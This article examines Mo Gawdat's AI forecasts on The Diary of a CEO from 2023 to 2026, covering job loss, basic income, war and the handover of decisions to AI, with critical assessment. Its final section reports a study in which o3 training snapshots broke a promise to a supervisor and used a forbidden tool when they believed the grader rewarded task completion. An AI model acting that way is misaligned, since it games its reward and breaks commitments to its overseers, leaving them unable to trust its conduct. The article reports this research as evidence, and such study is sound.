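# Mo Gawdat's later predictions about AI on The Diary of a CEO, 2025 and 2026

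## Who is Mo Gawdat, and what did he predict about AI on the podcast in 2023?

Mo Gawdat (born 1967) is an Egyptian author and former Google executive who has warned the public about artificial intelligence since 2021. He has made many of his forecasts on *The Diary of a CEO*, an interview podcast hosted by the British entrepreneur Steven Bartlett. In his two most recent appearances, in August 2025 and June 2026, he predicted a decade or more of hardship caused by people using AI badly, followed by an age of abundance with AI in charge. He had predicted much of this in a June 2023 interview, but at that time he thought people could still change the course.

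Gawdat studied civil engineering in Egypt and later took a business degree in the Netherlands. According to the notes to The Diary Of A CEO's *EMERGENCY EPISODE* (2023), he began as a systems engineer at IBM Egypt, moved to the technology company NCR in Abu Dhabi, spent seven and a half years at Microsoft and joined Google in 2007 to start its business in emerging markets. In 2013 he moved to Google X, the company's laboratory for speculative projects such as self-driving cars, and became its chief business officer. He left in 2018 to campaign for happiness, the subject of his first book, *Solve for Happy* (2017). He dedicated the book to his son Ali, who had died in 2014.

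His book on AI, *Scary Smart*, came out in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. In it, he argues that nobody will stop AI, that AI will become far more intelligent than people, and that its values will depend on how people behave, because it learns from them much as a child does.

Gawdat has worked in the part of a technology company that decides what to fund and how to respond to rivals, so his account of why firms race one another deserves some weight. His dates for technical milestones deserve less, because although he says he wrote code into his fifties, his senior posts at Google were commercial, and some of the technical explanations he gave in 2023 were shaky. He described machine learning as a cycle in which one program writes partly random code, a second tests it on pictures of cups, and the first then alters whichever version scored best. That roughly describes evolutionary search,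 but the networks behind ChatGPT learn differently. After each error, an algorithm calculates how much each of the network's internal numbers contributed to it and adjusts them all slightly.

His figures for machine intelligence were even looser. On the podcast he gave ChatGPT an IQ of 155 and suggested that a successor ten times smarter, with an IQ of 1,600, might be months away. Three weeks earlier, in *From the Moonshot Factory to Happiness* (2023), a speech to an investment firm's conference in Edinburgh, he had repeated an estimate that ChatGPT-4, which people were already using, had an IQ of 1,600. Neither number means much, because an IQ score ranks a person against other people and can't measure "ten times Einstein".

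### The podcast and his six appearances

Bartlett launched the show in 2017, according to IBTimes UK (2025). It was the second most popular podcast in the world on Spotify in 2025, behind *The Joe Rogan Experience*, according to the platform's annual ranking (Spotify, 2025). An undated World Economic Forum profile, *Steven Bartlett*, puts its audience at more than 60 million listens and views a month across all episodes.

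Gawdat has been a guest six times:

- 11 October 2021: *The Happiness Expert That Made 51 Million People Happier*, on happiness. AI seems to have come up only briefly, in the hope, as The Diary Of A CEO summarised it, that the next technological age could be a "Utopia".
- 19 May 2022: *Happiness Expert Returns*, on happiness again.
- 1 June 2023: the "emergency episode", on AI.
- 25 April 2024: *Mo Gawdat*, nearly three hours, mainly on stress. The advertised topics include a world that most people won't recognise in five years' time.
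- 4 August 2025: *Ex-Google Exec (Mo Gawdat) on AI*, on AI.
- 1 June 2026: *Tech Whistleblower*, on AI, and apparently his latest.

*How To Stop Stress From Hurting You*, a twenty-minute item from September 2024, is a clip from a longer episode, so it doesn't count as a separate visit.

Gawdat was promoting *Scary Smart* when he first came on the show. Bartlett later recalled telling a researcher not to bother with artificial intelligence, because nobody cared about it.

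### The emergency episode of June 2023

By the middle of 2023, an open letter signed by Elon Musk and many others had called for a six-month halt to AI development, and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, had left Google and was speaking about the dangers of AI. Bartlett opened the interview by calling it probably the most important he had ever recorded. It is available in an unofficial transcript, The Diary Of CEO's *Ex-Google Officer Finally Speaks Out On The Dangers Of AI!*, which has occasional errors ("RoboCop" appears as "RoboCup").

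Gawdat called AI a bigger challenge than climate change and "way bigger than COVID". He at first rejected the word "emergency" in favor of "urgency" because he feared panic would bring back the blame and rivalry of the pandemic, but about an hour later he called it "beyond an emergency". He thought people should protest in the streets, and he advised anyone without children to consider waiting a couple of years. He thought governments needed to act soon because they could regulate AI only until it became smarter than they were. He compared trying to control it after that to trying to call home an angry teenager.

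He expected the world to change soon: "we're not talking 2040. We're talking 2025, 2026." Many of his predictions for those years are too vague to check. For example, he said AI was more likely than climate change to cause something "incredibly disruptive" to the whole planet within two years. A few predictions were more definite. He expected "furlough with AI within the next year", meaning something like the pandemic schemes in which governments paid the wages of people sent home from work. He also offered to bet that Bartlett would be interviewing an AI on the show within two years.

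Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most or all tasks better than people. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human. In 2023, Gawdat did not distinguish between the two. He compared the AI systems of the day to single networks in a child's brain, each good at one thing, and said AGI would arrive when these joined into one or several brains "massively more intelligent than humans". That is closer to the usual meaning of superintelligence. By 2025 he was using "AGI" more modestly, to mean AI that is better than most people at everything (Fortune, 2025).

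Gawdat gave no year for AGI on the podcast, though in Edinburgh he had predicted a machine smarter than humans "by 2025 at the latest". For superintelligence, he repeated his book's forecast that machines would be a billion times smarter than people by 2045. He didn't say what that would mean or how anyone could measure it.

The third date, 2037, was when Gawdat now set the opening scene of *Scary Smart*, in which he and the reader sit somewhere remote, either hiding from the machines or at leisure because the machines have taken over the work. He had previously set it in 2055. Bartlett asked him to bet on one version, but Gawdat chose neither and said they would be hiding "from what humans are doing with the machines". He thought things would improve in the 2040s, though he also spoke of "very unfamiliar territory" lasting until the end of that decade if people failed to act. In his more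 optimistic Edinburgh timetable, AI would go through a "teenage" stage from 2027 to 2037 and then grow up, with utopia to follow.

**People as the threat.** His answer about the island sums up most of his position. He put the chance of killer robots hunting people at zero. He said the same, at least for the next 50 to 100 years, of two other scenarios: an AI that wipes people out as a side effect of pursuing its own goal, and an AI that exterminates them like pests. He reasoned that people would control any such machine first. Its owners would use it as a weapon, or a rival state would strike on learning that a machine controlled its enemy's nuclear arsenal, so people would do the killing before any AI chose to. This argument gives some reason to worry about human misuse first, but it doesn't show that the later risk from AI itself is zero, because misuse might not kill everyone and the machines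 would still exist afterwards.

Gawdat spoke unusually warmly about the machines themselves. At Google X he used to walk past a group of robot arms that were learning by trial and error to pick up children's toys. They failed for a long time. One Friday a single arm picked up a yellow ball, and by Monday every arm was picking up every yellow ball. He says he saw "a sentience" in the arms and decided then to leave. The story shows that machines can pass a discovery to one another faster than people can, but it is poor evidence that the arms felt anything. He defined sentience as free will and awareness, and fear as a calculation that the future is less safe than the present. These definitions are so broad that much ordinary software would meet them.

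Gawdat predicted that AI would cause mass job losses and eliminate whole categories of work. "It may take a year. It may take seven," he said, and added that it didn't matter which. He expected people to lose work first to other workers, because within a couple of years each person skilled with AI would do the work of ten who were not. Later, machines would take over most production, and human work would survive as hand-built cars have, in a small market of buyers who care who made the product. He included his own books and Bartlett's podcast in this prediction.

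Gawdat said that only human connection would hold its value in the medium term. But when Bartlett raised robot companions and an influencer whose AI copy had earned about $70,000 in a week, Gawdat agreed that some people would come to prefer artificial company to human company. He didn't reconcile the two predictions, and if the second was right, work based on human connection was less safe than he had suggested.

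He therefore wanted governments to prepare a universal basic income (UBI), a regular state payment to everyone, whether or not they work. He said the need for it was "much closer than people think".

**Three mistakes.** Gawdat compared the state of AI to the moment in the video game Tetris when a player drops one block in the wrong place. The game goes on for some minutes, but the player knows how it will end. The industry had misplaced its block, he said, by doing what "we always said" it must not do before anyone could be sure that AI had people's interests in mind:

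1. It put AI on the open internet.
2. It taught AI to write code.
3. It let AI agents, programs that act on their own, work with other AIs and prompt them.

The second and third together worried him most. A system that writes code can improve the code it runs on, and he said a person might prompt it 200 times a day, while agents could do so two million times an hour, so human speed would no longer limit the process. The mechanism is plausible, but he gave no source for the numbers and named no agreement or body that had set the three rules. As a supporting example, he said Google's chatbot Bard had picked up Persian without being shown any, but then conceded that its training data might have contained some.

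He blamed competition for all three. *Scary Smart* describes a series of "inevitables", the first of which is that AI will not be stopped, because no company or country trusts the others to stop. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be better off holding back together, but whoever holds back alone loses. Gawdat said that Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, had answered the open letter by saying he couldn't stop while his rivals carried on.

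**Remedies.** Gawdat's main demand was a 98% tax on businesses that run on AI, to slow them down and to support the people they displaced. Later in the interview he put the rate at "70, 80". He never settled whether the tax would fall on profit or on sales, though few businesses could survive losing even 70% of their sales. Bartlett objected that developers would simply move to Dubai. "You're right," Gawdat replied. "Did I ever say we have an answer to this?" He added that companies would also give their AI another name to escape the tax.

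He also advised investors to put money into AI that solves real problems for a billion people, which he thought would pay best too. Developers, he said, should write ethical code or leave their jobs. Ordinary users should be "good parents", because AI would form its values from the way people treat it and each other. By his calculation, which he didn't show, 1% of humanity setting a good example would be enough. He compared AI to Superman, who became a hero only because the couple who raised him told him to protect and serve. The comparison overstates users' influence, because a conversation with a chatbot doesn't in itself change the model, and the company that owns it decides which text and ratings go into training the next one.

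The good-parent idea mattered more to his case than the tax did. Gawdat held that intelligence leads towards care for other living things, so a much smarter AI would see no need to destroy anyone. It might restrict how people live, he said, but killing them would be "a stupid answer". When Bartlett asked why, he said only, "That's where intelligence leads me so far." Bartlett objected that a machine that noticed people heating the planet might sensibly decide to get rid of them. Gawdat replied that the cause would then be humans being annoying, not the machine, but this doesn't answer the objection. He had already conceded that some intelligent people don't care about others, which he attributed to their values. If intelligent people can lack good values, intelligent machines might too, and then a good outcome depends on somebody teaching them those values well.

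In 2023 Gawdat said that a future in which AI has people's best interests in mind was "a likely scenario" and that "we can affect that scenario". If people took the danger seriously, he said, there was "a very, very good possibility of making things better". Near the end of the episode he admitted that he had looked for a simple way to stop people abusing the technology and hadn't found one, though he believed one must exist. In *The Next 15 Years Will Be Hell Before We Get To Heaven!* (2025), he told Bartlett that he had changed his mind and that a period of dystopia was now unavoidable.

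## Why does he expect a decade or more of hardship first?

Gawdat expects hardship because he thinks AI makes its owners better at whatever they already want to do, and he has a low opinion of what they want. He compared it to a car, which multiplies how fast a person can travel. He told Bartlett in August 2025 that AI would "magnify the evil that men can do". When Bartlett spoke of twelve years of AI dystopia, Gawdat corrected him, calling it a "human-induced dystopia using AI". (Quotations from that episode follow the unofficial transcript published by The Singju Post (2025).) *The World Will Enter a 15-Year AI Dystopia in 2027*, Gizmodo's report on the episode, quoted him giving "stupidity" as the cause.

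Gawdat only partly blames the people who build AI, and he doesn't blame the machines. In *Broken Promises*, a post from his book in progress, *Alive*, Gawdat (2025) asked readers not to blame the engineers, who had believed they were improving the world. He was harder on investors in *Ex-Google Officer on AI, Capitalism, and the Future of Humanity*, an interview for Info-Tech Research Group's podcast. He said there that most AI investment goes into killing, spying, gambling and selling, and that "defence" is the polite word for killing. He gave no figures, and his list leaves out coding tools and general assistants.

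He thinks decent people can't stop this because of the race he described in 2023. He now added that Sundar Pichai, whom he likes, is "liable by law" to keep advancing AI for Google's shareholders. That overstates the law, which gives American directors wide discretion over how to serve shareholders. His other example better shows how fear of a rival can drive a race. The United States built the atomic bomb because it feared a German one, although Germany had by then given up serious work on it.

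The length of the dystopia is the least supported part of Gawdat's prediction. "I count it exactly as 12 to 15 years," he said, with a clear slide starting in 2027. When Bartlett asked why, he talked about money and war but didn't explain the number. He expects the dystopia to end at the handover, when competition forces leaders to leave major decisions to AI, so his estimate of its length depends on when he expects the handover. In the Info-Tech interview he said the handover was 12 to 15 years away, then a few minutes later said 5 to 7 years, "maybe 12 years at most". He also said in that interview that people could still change how long the dystopia lasts and how bad it gets. He calls it inevitable mainly because he thinks it has already begun.

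### FACE RIPS

Gawdat groups the damage under the acronym FACE RIPS, which stands for the parts of life he expects AI to redefine. He doesn't say what the S stands for, and *FACE RIP*, a machine-written summary of another of his interviews, omits it. Bartlett tried to go through the letters with him, but they digressed.

- Freedom: Gawdat says his bank suspends his account every six weeks and asks for another document because of his origins, while colleagues of other ethnicities get no such requests. He expects more of this as monitoring spreads. He also imagines an AI assistant that books one airline over another because somebody earns a commission, without the traveller ever finding out.
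- Accountability: he called this, "hands down", the problem with the world today. Nobody can hold the builders of a world-changing AI to account, he said, and leaders have learned to ignore public opinion. His examples included President Trump's tariffs and the Epstein files, neither of which has much to do with AI.
- Connection and equality: for connection, the nearest he came to an example was social media, which in his view promised to bring people together and left many of them lonelier. For equality he offered a sum. If everyone can borrow 4,000 IQ points from AI in three years' time, a natural gap of 30 points between two people stops mattering. The sum misuses IQ as his 2023 figures did, though AI could still narrow differences in skill. He thinks everyone outside the top 1% would be equal as "peasants".
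- Economics: someone will become a trillionaire through AI investments before 2030, he said, while machines take everyone else's job.
- Reality: he gave no example under this letter. He did want a law requiring labels on AI-generated video, so he presumably had fakes in mind. *FACE RIP* mentions a story of his about six weeks of growing attachment to a dating profile with AI-generated texts, photographs and voice.
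- Innovation and business: again he gave no example under the letter itself. According to the same summary, he has called AI "our last innovation", because AIs are starting to build their own successors.
- Power: a $3,000 drone attacks an American warship.

### Drones, surveillance and war

The drone is part of Gawdat's argument about power, which also explains most of the other letters. The best hunter in a tribe could feed it for a few extra days, and the best farmer could feed it for a season. The best industrialist could employ a city, and the best technologists became billionaires. Gawdat says that at each step the tool that did most of the work became more powerful, from the spear to the soil, the factory and the network. He says AI is the next such tool, and whoever owns it will hold more power than any of these people did.

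Meanwhile, technology gives weak groups cheap ways to hurt strong ones. The Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen, have used $3,000 drones against ships and aircraft that Gawdat values at hundreds of millions of dollars. He calls this a "democracy of power" and expects it in economics and technology too. In his account, the powerful no longer know where the next threat will come from, so they watch everyone and demand "forced compliance", which takes freedom even from people who pose no threat.

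This is one of the better parts of his case, although comparing the prices exaggerates it. A cheap drone seldom destroys a warship, but it usually makes the navy spend far more than $3,000 to shoot it down. A larger problem is that his argument requires AI both to concentrate power and to spread it. As evidence that AI spreads power, Gawdat pointed to DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose model, by his figures, did the same job as its American rivals at a thirtieth of the cost and could run on a private computer with no internet connection. If such models keep up, the owners of the digital soil will have less of a monopoly than he fears, but if they fall behind, the threat from below is smaller. Both pressures can exist at once, but he never says how strong either must be to cause mass surveillance.

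In the June 2026 episode, Gawdat ranked autonomous weapons above job loss as a risk. He and Bartlett had already laid out the reasoning in 2025. Bartlett relayed the weapons makers' claim that machines save soldiers' lives, and Gawdat answered that they save only "our soldiers". Bartlett then suggested that making war cheaper would lead to more of it, since the public gets less angry about losing a piece of metal, and Gawdat agreed completely. This danger is worth taking seriously because it requires only weapons that work well enough, not superintelligence or mass unemployment. Gawdat told Info-Tech that autonomous killing with AI had already happened in the Middle East in 2024, but he identified no weapon or incident. His account also doesn't distinguish software that recommends a target to an officer from a weapon that picks its own.

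His theory of why wars start is much weaker. He said that "real money" comes from lending, and that nothing gives governments as much reason to borrow as war. He also said that weapons lose value over 10 to 30 years, so armies use them up to buy new ones. He put the cost of the current American arsenal at $24 to $26 trillion, a figure he got from his AI assistant, Trixie. He estimated American military spending at a trillion dollars a year, so the arsenal would take up the entire budget for about 25 years, with nothing left for wages or fuel.

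The argument wouldn't work even if the figure were sound. Lenders and arms firms do profit from wars, but that doesn't show that they start them, and Gawdat named no war that a lender had caused. Bartlett pointed out that lenders and arms firms would still need a president to give the order, and suggested that leaders fight for status. Gawdat replied that "the story is manufactured" after the decision, which leaves open who makes it. The rest of his argument about power doesn't depend on his claim about lenders, because leaders who want status or are afraid would misuse AI just as readily.

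### Will new jobs replace the old ones?

Gawdat bases the economic half of the dystopia on what he calls labour arbitrage. "I pay you a dollar", he told Bartlett, and "I sell it for two". He says the cost of materials and machines doesn't change this, because other workers made those and somebody took a margin on their labour too. This resembles the labour theory of value associated with Karl Marx, which most economists now reject because land, risk and waiting also earn a return. It also conflicts with his forecast that AI will produce trillionaires, because if all profit came from underpaying workers, a company without workers would make none. His argument requires only the more modest claim that firms will replace a worker whenever a machine does the job more cheaply.

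He expects this to happen in two stages. First comes an era of augmented intelligence, in which people do their jobs with AI's help, and then an era of machine mastery, in which AI does the whole job "without a human in the loop". His example of the first stage is a call centre that gives the opening part of each call to AI and then needs 1,800 agents instead of 2,000, so 200 people lose their jobs even though the centre still employs agents. He added that he was "just making that number up".

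Gawdat expects office work to go first, because AI can already produce words and designs, whereas replacing manual workers requires robots. He thought robots were four or five years behind, partly because engineers insist on giving them human shapes, and that factories would then need a long time to build enough of them. He agreed with Geoffrey Hinton's advice to train as a plumber, but thought it would hold for only five to ten years. His exception is driverless cars, which are robots that already replace workers and look nothing like people. The order is plausible, but his explanation puts too much weight on shape, since gripping and fitting things in cramped, unfamiliar places is hard for a machine of any design.

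Bartlett objected several times that new jobs would appear. He said that people feared for the coal industry when steam engines became more efficient, but they found so many new uses for cheap steam power that the industry boomed. This effect is known as the Jevons paradox. He suggested that cheaper software would likewise lead to far more software. He also asked whether Gawdat was using the money he saved on developers to hire other kinds of staff. Gawdat didn't say, but he called the idea of new jobs "absolute crap" and challenged Bartlett to name one that an AI or a robot couldn't do.

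Bartlett gave his girlfriend's breathwork retreats as an example of work based on human connection. Gawdat agreed that such work would grow, but asked how many of these jobs there were compared with accounting jobs, and who paid for the retreats. Bartlett conceded that the customers were people such as accountants. He also said that his three assistants would keep their jobs and do other things, such as looking after his sick dog. Gawdat wondered whether Bartlett would still need all three.

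The coal comparison fits Gawdat's stage in which people work with AI, but not the one in which AI does the whole job. The Jevons paradox predicts more use of whatever becomes more productive. In the first stage, workers become more productive, so a firm may want more engineers because each can build more. In the second, the extra demand is for chips and electricity.

One example is his own start-up, Emma Love, a service for finding and keeping a partner. It consisted of Gawdat, one or two engineers and "a lot of AIs", and he says it would once have needed 350 developers. But nobody dismissed 350 people, and he might never have started the company if he had had to pay that many, so it may be a new business that exists because of AI.

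"Name me one" is also a poor test. Bartlett argued that people in earlier revolutions couldn't see the new jobs coming, and the record supports him. About 60% of American workers in 2018 had job titles that did not exist in 1940, according to research cited in *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026). *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026) names some candidates for the present wave, including "Agentic System Monitor" and "AI Quality Reviewer". A better AI could presumably do those jobs too. But people can keep jobs that machines do better if the machines have more valuable things to do. That protection fades as machines become cheap and plentiful, because the wage a person must accept to compete may fall below what it costs to live.

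Gawdat's main answer to the historical argument was that earlier machines replaced physical labour, so people moved to mental work, which AI is now replacing. Economists frame the same dispute as a race between displacement, in which machines take over tasks, and reinstatement, in which new tasks appear that people do better. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, cite findings that displacement has intensified over the past forty years while new work has sometimes lagged behind. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* assumes that new tasks will make up for 50% to 80% of the losses from AI, but this range is a judgement based on earlier automation, not a measurement.

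The strongest evidence for Bartlett comes from the spread of computers. Esposito and Zhang found that between 1982 and 1998, new American firms added an average of 2.78 million jobs a year while existing firms lost nearly a million. By 1998, firms founded since 1978 employed 42% of workers on payrolls. Anyone who looked only at established employers would have thought that work was disappearing. Some of this pattern would appear in any period, because a new firm starts with no jobs and so can't lose any overall in its first year.

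In their simulations, a sudden jump in AI's efficiency cuts paid hours by 4.6% at once. If the same gain is spread over seven years, hours dip by only about 0.25% and recover after roughly seven years. Both authors work at micro1, an AI company, so they have an interest in a reassuring answer. But they also report that job flows up to early 2026 fit their model no better than they fit the assumption that AI has had no effect.

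One assumption in the model shows exactly where Gawdat parts company with it. Every task that AI takes over still needs some paid human time for checking and correction. If AI does a share *a* of the tasks, and checking takes a fraction *v* of the time a person used to need, the human labour in each unit of output is

1 − (1 − *v*) × *a*

Suppose AI does everything except checking, which takes people a tenth of the time the whole job used to take. Each unit then needs a tenth of the labour, and a tenfold rise in output would bring back all the hours. In Gawdat's machine mastery, *v*, the share of the old labour time spent on checking, is zero. Existing products would then provide no work for people, however much output rose. The history of computers does not settle whether *v* will reach zero, or in how many jobs.

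In other recent models, the outcome also depends on whether new tasks keep pace with automation. In *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026), job losses lead to further job losses only past a certain threshold, which rises as people find new tasks faster, though the paper gives reasons to think that losses may outpace new tasks this time. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), workers' share of income settles at about 40% if no new tasks appear and about 60% if new tasks balance automation. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) reviews the wider evidence and rejects the views that AI is harmless and that mass displacement is certain.

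So Gawdat has no basis for being "100%" sure that new jobs won't come. He partly admitted this when he said, in the same exchange, that he was "not sure about anything". When Bartlett asked whether his warning was another false alarm, like the one over tractors, he replied, "It could be. I'm begging that I'm wrong."

Gawdat had a better reply, which doesn't depend on his being right about the numbers. Some friends had told him that displaced Americans would become entrepreneurs. He asked whether they expected that of a truck driver, or of a single mother with three jobs. New work often goes to different people in different places, and Esposito and Zhang themselves warn that adjustment can take a generation. A decade of hardship is quite possible even if Bartlett is right about the eventual outcome.

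### Customers and the basic income

If enough people lose their wages, Gawdat expects the firms that replaced them to suffer too. He said consumption makes up 62% of the American economy (the usual figure is nearer 68%), so people must be able to afford what the machines produce. Even a breathwork teacher, whose work hasn't been automated, would lose clients if accountants lost their jobs.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas built a formal model of almost the same idea. Suppose a worker costs $100 for a task and AI costs $30. A firm that automates the task saves $70. The displaced worker makes up 30% of the lost pay elsewhere and would have spent half of the missing $70 on the industry's products, so the industry loses $35 in sales. With ten equal firms, the one that automated bears only $3.50 of that loss and its rivals bear the rest. Each firm therefore gains by automating more than is best for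 the firms as a group, which leaves both workers and owners poorer than they need to be. In an industry with very many firms, these numbers lead to twice as much automation as the firms would choose jointly.

The model supports Gawdat's suspicion that businesses could see the damage coming and carry on anyway. But it undermines his hope for a society in which AI did 60% of the work and everyone kept a job with a ten-hour week, so that people still had money to spend. Bartlett replied that whichever country or company pursued the highest profits would beat the generous ones. Gawdat pointed to nuclear treaties as proof that rivals can cooperate. In the model, however, voluntary agreements between competing firms fail because each firm does better by breaking them. A tax on each automated task would work in the model, but a tax on profits, which was one version of Gawdat's 2023 proposal, would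 not.

Still, the model isolates one danger and doesn't measure its size. In its basic form, owners spend none of their profits on the industry's products and wages stay fixed. Relaxing both assumptions shrinks the problem but doesn't eliminate it. The problem arises only when displaced workers fail to recover their incomes, so the argument again depends on whether new jobs appear. Gawdat also says little about prices during the dystopia. He expects AI to push the cost of making things almost to zero, but he places the benefit of lower prices in the utopia. If prices fall earlier, along with wages, people can buy more with less money.

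In 2023 Gawdat wanted governments to prepare a universal basic income, which would give people money to spend again. By 2025 he doubted it would last. Taxes on the owners of AI and robots would have to pay for it, and people who think in terms of labour arbitrage would see everyone living on it as "not producing anything" and "costing me money". He expected such people to grant recipients the income and then, "three weeks later, give them less". He called the result *Elysium*, after the 2013 film in which the rich live on a space station while everyone else lives on a ruined Earth.

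This is hard to reconcile with the argument about customers. Owners who need people to buy their products have a reason to keep the basic income up. Each would prefer the others to pay for it, so they might still underfund it, though all of them would lose by it. The scenario in *Elysium* requires a later stage, in which machines supply the owners with everything they want and they no longer need customers. Gawdat moves between the two situations without saying when one turns into the other.

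Even at that later stage, cutting people off wouldn't save the owners much. In an interview by Wilbin about a machine economy hundreds or thousands of times the size of today's, one speaker doubted that people who produced nothing would keep their property rights, but said that they might, and that keeping them alive would be very cheap. If goods cost almost nothing, as Gawdat assumes, the owners could also easily afford a basic income. Whether they would have to pay it depends on whether voters could still make them, and Gawdat thinks accountability will be the first thing to disappear.

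## Why does he think AI in charge would bring abundance, and what should people do until then?

Gawdat doesn't expect voters to win back control. In the August 2025 episode of The Diary Of A CEO, he said that the "evil people at the top" would not be replaced by the public, and that competition would make them replace themselves with AI. He calls this handover humanity's "salvation". Put in order, his argument from the 2025 and 2026 episodes has five steps:

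1. Rivals have to use the best decision-maker they can get, because whoever keeps a worse one loses.
2. Once AI decides better than people do, leaders will therefore leave the important decisions to it.
3. A superintelligence avoids waste, and killing people is wasteful.
4. As beings become more intelligent, they care for a widening circle of other beings.
5. Separate AIs will end up as "one brain", so no rival AIs will remain to fight each other.

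He concludes that people will be safer and richer under AI than under their present leaders.

### The abundance he pictures

Gawdat expects that after the handover, machines will do the work and run on cheap energy, so making things will cost almost nothing. He called the result "communism that functions", and said the rich could keep their yachts and get more. He said people would forage for an iPhone as hunter-gatherers foraged for berries, because "nanophysics" would build it out of thin air. A robot would mend a car for a few cents' worth of energy.

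Gawdat thinks most people would be happy without jobs, and calls the idea that work is the purpose of life a "capitalist lie". He said hunter-gatherers hunted once a week, gathered food for a couple of hours a day and spent the rest of their time talking, exploring and making love. Anthropologists have made similar estimates of the time some foragers spent getting food, but preparing it took more hours. When Bartlett said he enjoyed building his business, Gawdat told him he could carry on doing it for pleasure.

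Gawdat also said that a government that found the basic income too expensive might give each person a room of one metre by three, a headset and a sedative, and let them live virtual lives for 23 hours a day. He called this "creepy" compared with the life people have now, but also "the most humane way of handling UBI", as long as nobody had to accept it.

Automation could make many goods very cheap, but people would still compete for things it can't make more of, such as seafront and front-row seats at a concert. Energy "out of thin air" has no basis in physics, and greater intelligence wouldn't change that. Gawdat also told people not to "over consume", which means somebody must set limits. He said the AI would "definitely" not let Bartlett fly back and forth between London and California, so even in utopia people couldn't have everything they asked for.

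### Why leaders would hand over

Gawdat called the handover of control to AI the "second dilemma" in 2025 and the "fourth inevitable" in 2026. He argues that if China gives an AI control of its arsenal, America must do the same. He thinks people have long been in the habit of deferring to machines. When he worked at Google and the software indicated that another server was needed somewhere, the engineers installed it without checking, because the software had data on billions of transactions and they didn't. He asked what value a person could add once AI has an IQ of 60,000.

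This is plausible wherever speed decides the outcome. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has reasoned similarly about weapons. He told CBS in February that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deployed them first (Mills, 2026, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*).

Competition explains less about who sets the goals. A president can let an AI plan a campaign and still decide what the campaign is for. Gawdat says leaders will delegate to hold on to power, which gives them a strong reason to keep that decision. An AI that efficiently carried out their wishes would prolong the dystopia, which Gawdat described as superintelligent AI "reporting to stupid leaders". The handover would save people only if the AI abandoned its leaders' goals for better ones.

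The race may also be easier to stop than he thinks. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported in September that AI executives and researchers increasingly believed they couldn't safely slow down alone, and were asking governments, rivals and outside institutions to restrain everyone. That supports his account of the pressure on each company, but governments can more easily regulate companies that want limits.

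### Would a superintelligence avoid waste?

Gawdat begins with entropy, which he describes as the universe's tendency to break down. Spilled tea doesn't return to the mug, and an untended garden becomes a jungle. Intelligence brings order, he says, and the more intelligent a being is, the less it wastes in doing so. He calls this the minimum energy principle. Someone who can build a business for $200,000 won't spend a million. He concludes that a superintelligence wouldn't kill a million people, because that would waste "energy, explosives, money, power and people".

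In physics, the name means something else. An isolated system, which exchanges nothing with its surroundings, moves towards the state with the highest entropy. The minimum energy principle restates this law for a system that can give off energy. If its entropy *S* and volume *V* stay fixed, its internal energy *U* can only fall or stay the same as it approaches equilibrium:

d*U* ≤ 0 (at constant *S* and *V*)

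As a rough example, a ball in a bowl loses energy to friction until it rests at the bottom. Living things and computers, however, keep going only by taking in energy and staying away from that resting state, so none of this makes intelligent beings use energy sparingly.

Gawdat's argument relies on the everyday idea that a clever agent gets what it wants with the least waste. That idea is reasonable, but what counts as waste depends on what the agent wants. A well-run slaughterhouse, for example, wastes very little. An engineered virus would use few explosives and little money, so "people" is the only item on his list that would rule it out. But an AI would count dead people as waste only if it already valued people, which is what he was trying to prove. Efficiency does give AIs a reason not to fight each other, since war usually leaves both sides worse off than a settlement would, but it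 would protect people only while they could still fight back.

Bartlett asked whether an efficient AI would object to people making demands on health and social services, and Gawdat said that was "definitely true". Bartlett said the AI then wouldn't want him to have children, because they would be an inefficiency. Gawdat replied that this assumed life was an inefficiency. He said people think in terms of scarcity, so they assume more children take more, but nature creates abundance by making more life. In his example, nature makes more deer instead of killing tigers to save the deer. The tigers eat the weakest deer, the tigers' dung feeds the trees, and the deer eat the leaves.

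In this reply, Gawdat replaces thrift with a different goal, having as much life as possible, but he doesn't explain why an AI would adopt it. The reply is also little comfort to a parent, because in his example the forest does well but the weakest deer still get eaten.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known version of the general objection in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He argued that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, and called this the orthogonality thesis. *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics* compares it to David Hume's view that reason and morality are independent, and suggests that "efficiency" would be a better word than "intelligence" for what the thesis describes. Gawdat expects AI to be efficient, but on this view its efficiency doesn't show what it is trying to do. Bostrom also argued that agents with very different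 final goals would want many of the same things to achieve them, such as resources. An AI trying to reduce waste might decide to use farmland for something other than feeding people.

The thesis is about what is possible, so it doesn't show that a hostile superintelligence is likely, and some philosophers doubt the thesis itself. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. His preference looks like a mistake, and perhaps a sufficiently intelligent being would correct such mistakes. Gawdat relies on a similar idea. He said that an AI ordered to cut humanity from seven billion people to one would eventually answer, "That's the wrong objective", as any smart person would. But smart people have taken part in mass murder. Eight of the fifteen men at the 1942 Wannsee conference, which coordinated the murder of Europe's Jews, had doctorates.

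Experiments on current models also suggest that training shapes an AI's aims. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to please the user, another to please OpenAI's leadership, and a third to please the "grader", the automated process that scores a model's answers. On short programming tasks, each copy favoured the party it had learned to please. All three started with the same abilities, so the difference came from the training.

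The same team took snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model from one training run, before any safety training. They used invented documents to teach one copy of each snapshot that its grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty. They taught a second copy the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a forbidden tool that the task required. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), reports that a late snapshot broke its promise 87% of the time if it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% if it believed the grader rewarded honesty. The figures for an earlier snapshot were 40% and 24%. After more training, the model's honesty depended more on what it thought would earn a reward. These snapshots are far less capable than a superintelligence, but the results are no evidence that good values develop on their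 own as ability grows.

### The widening circle and the single brain

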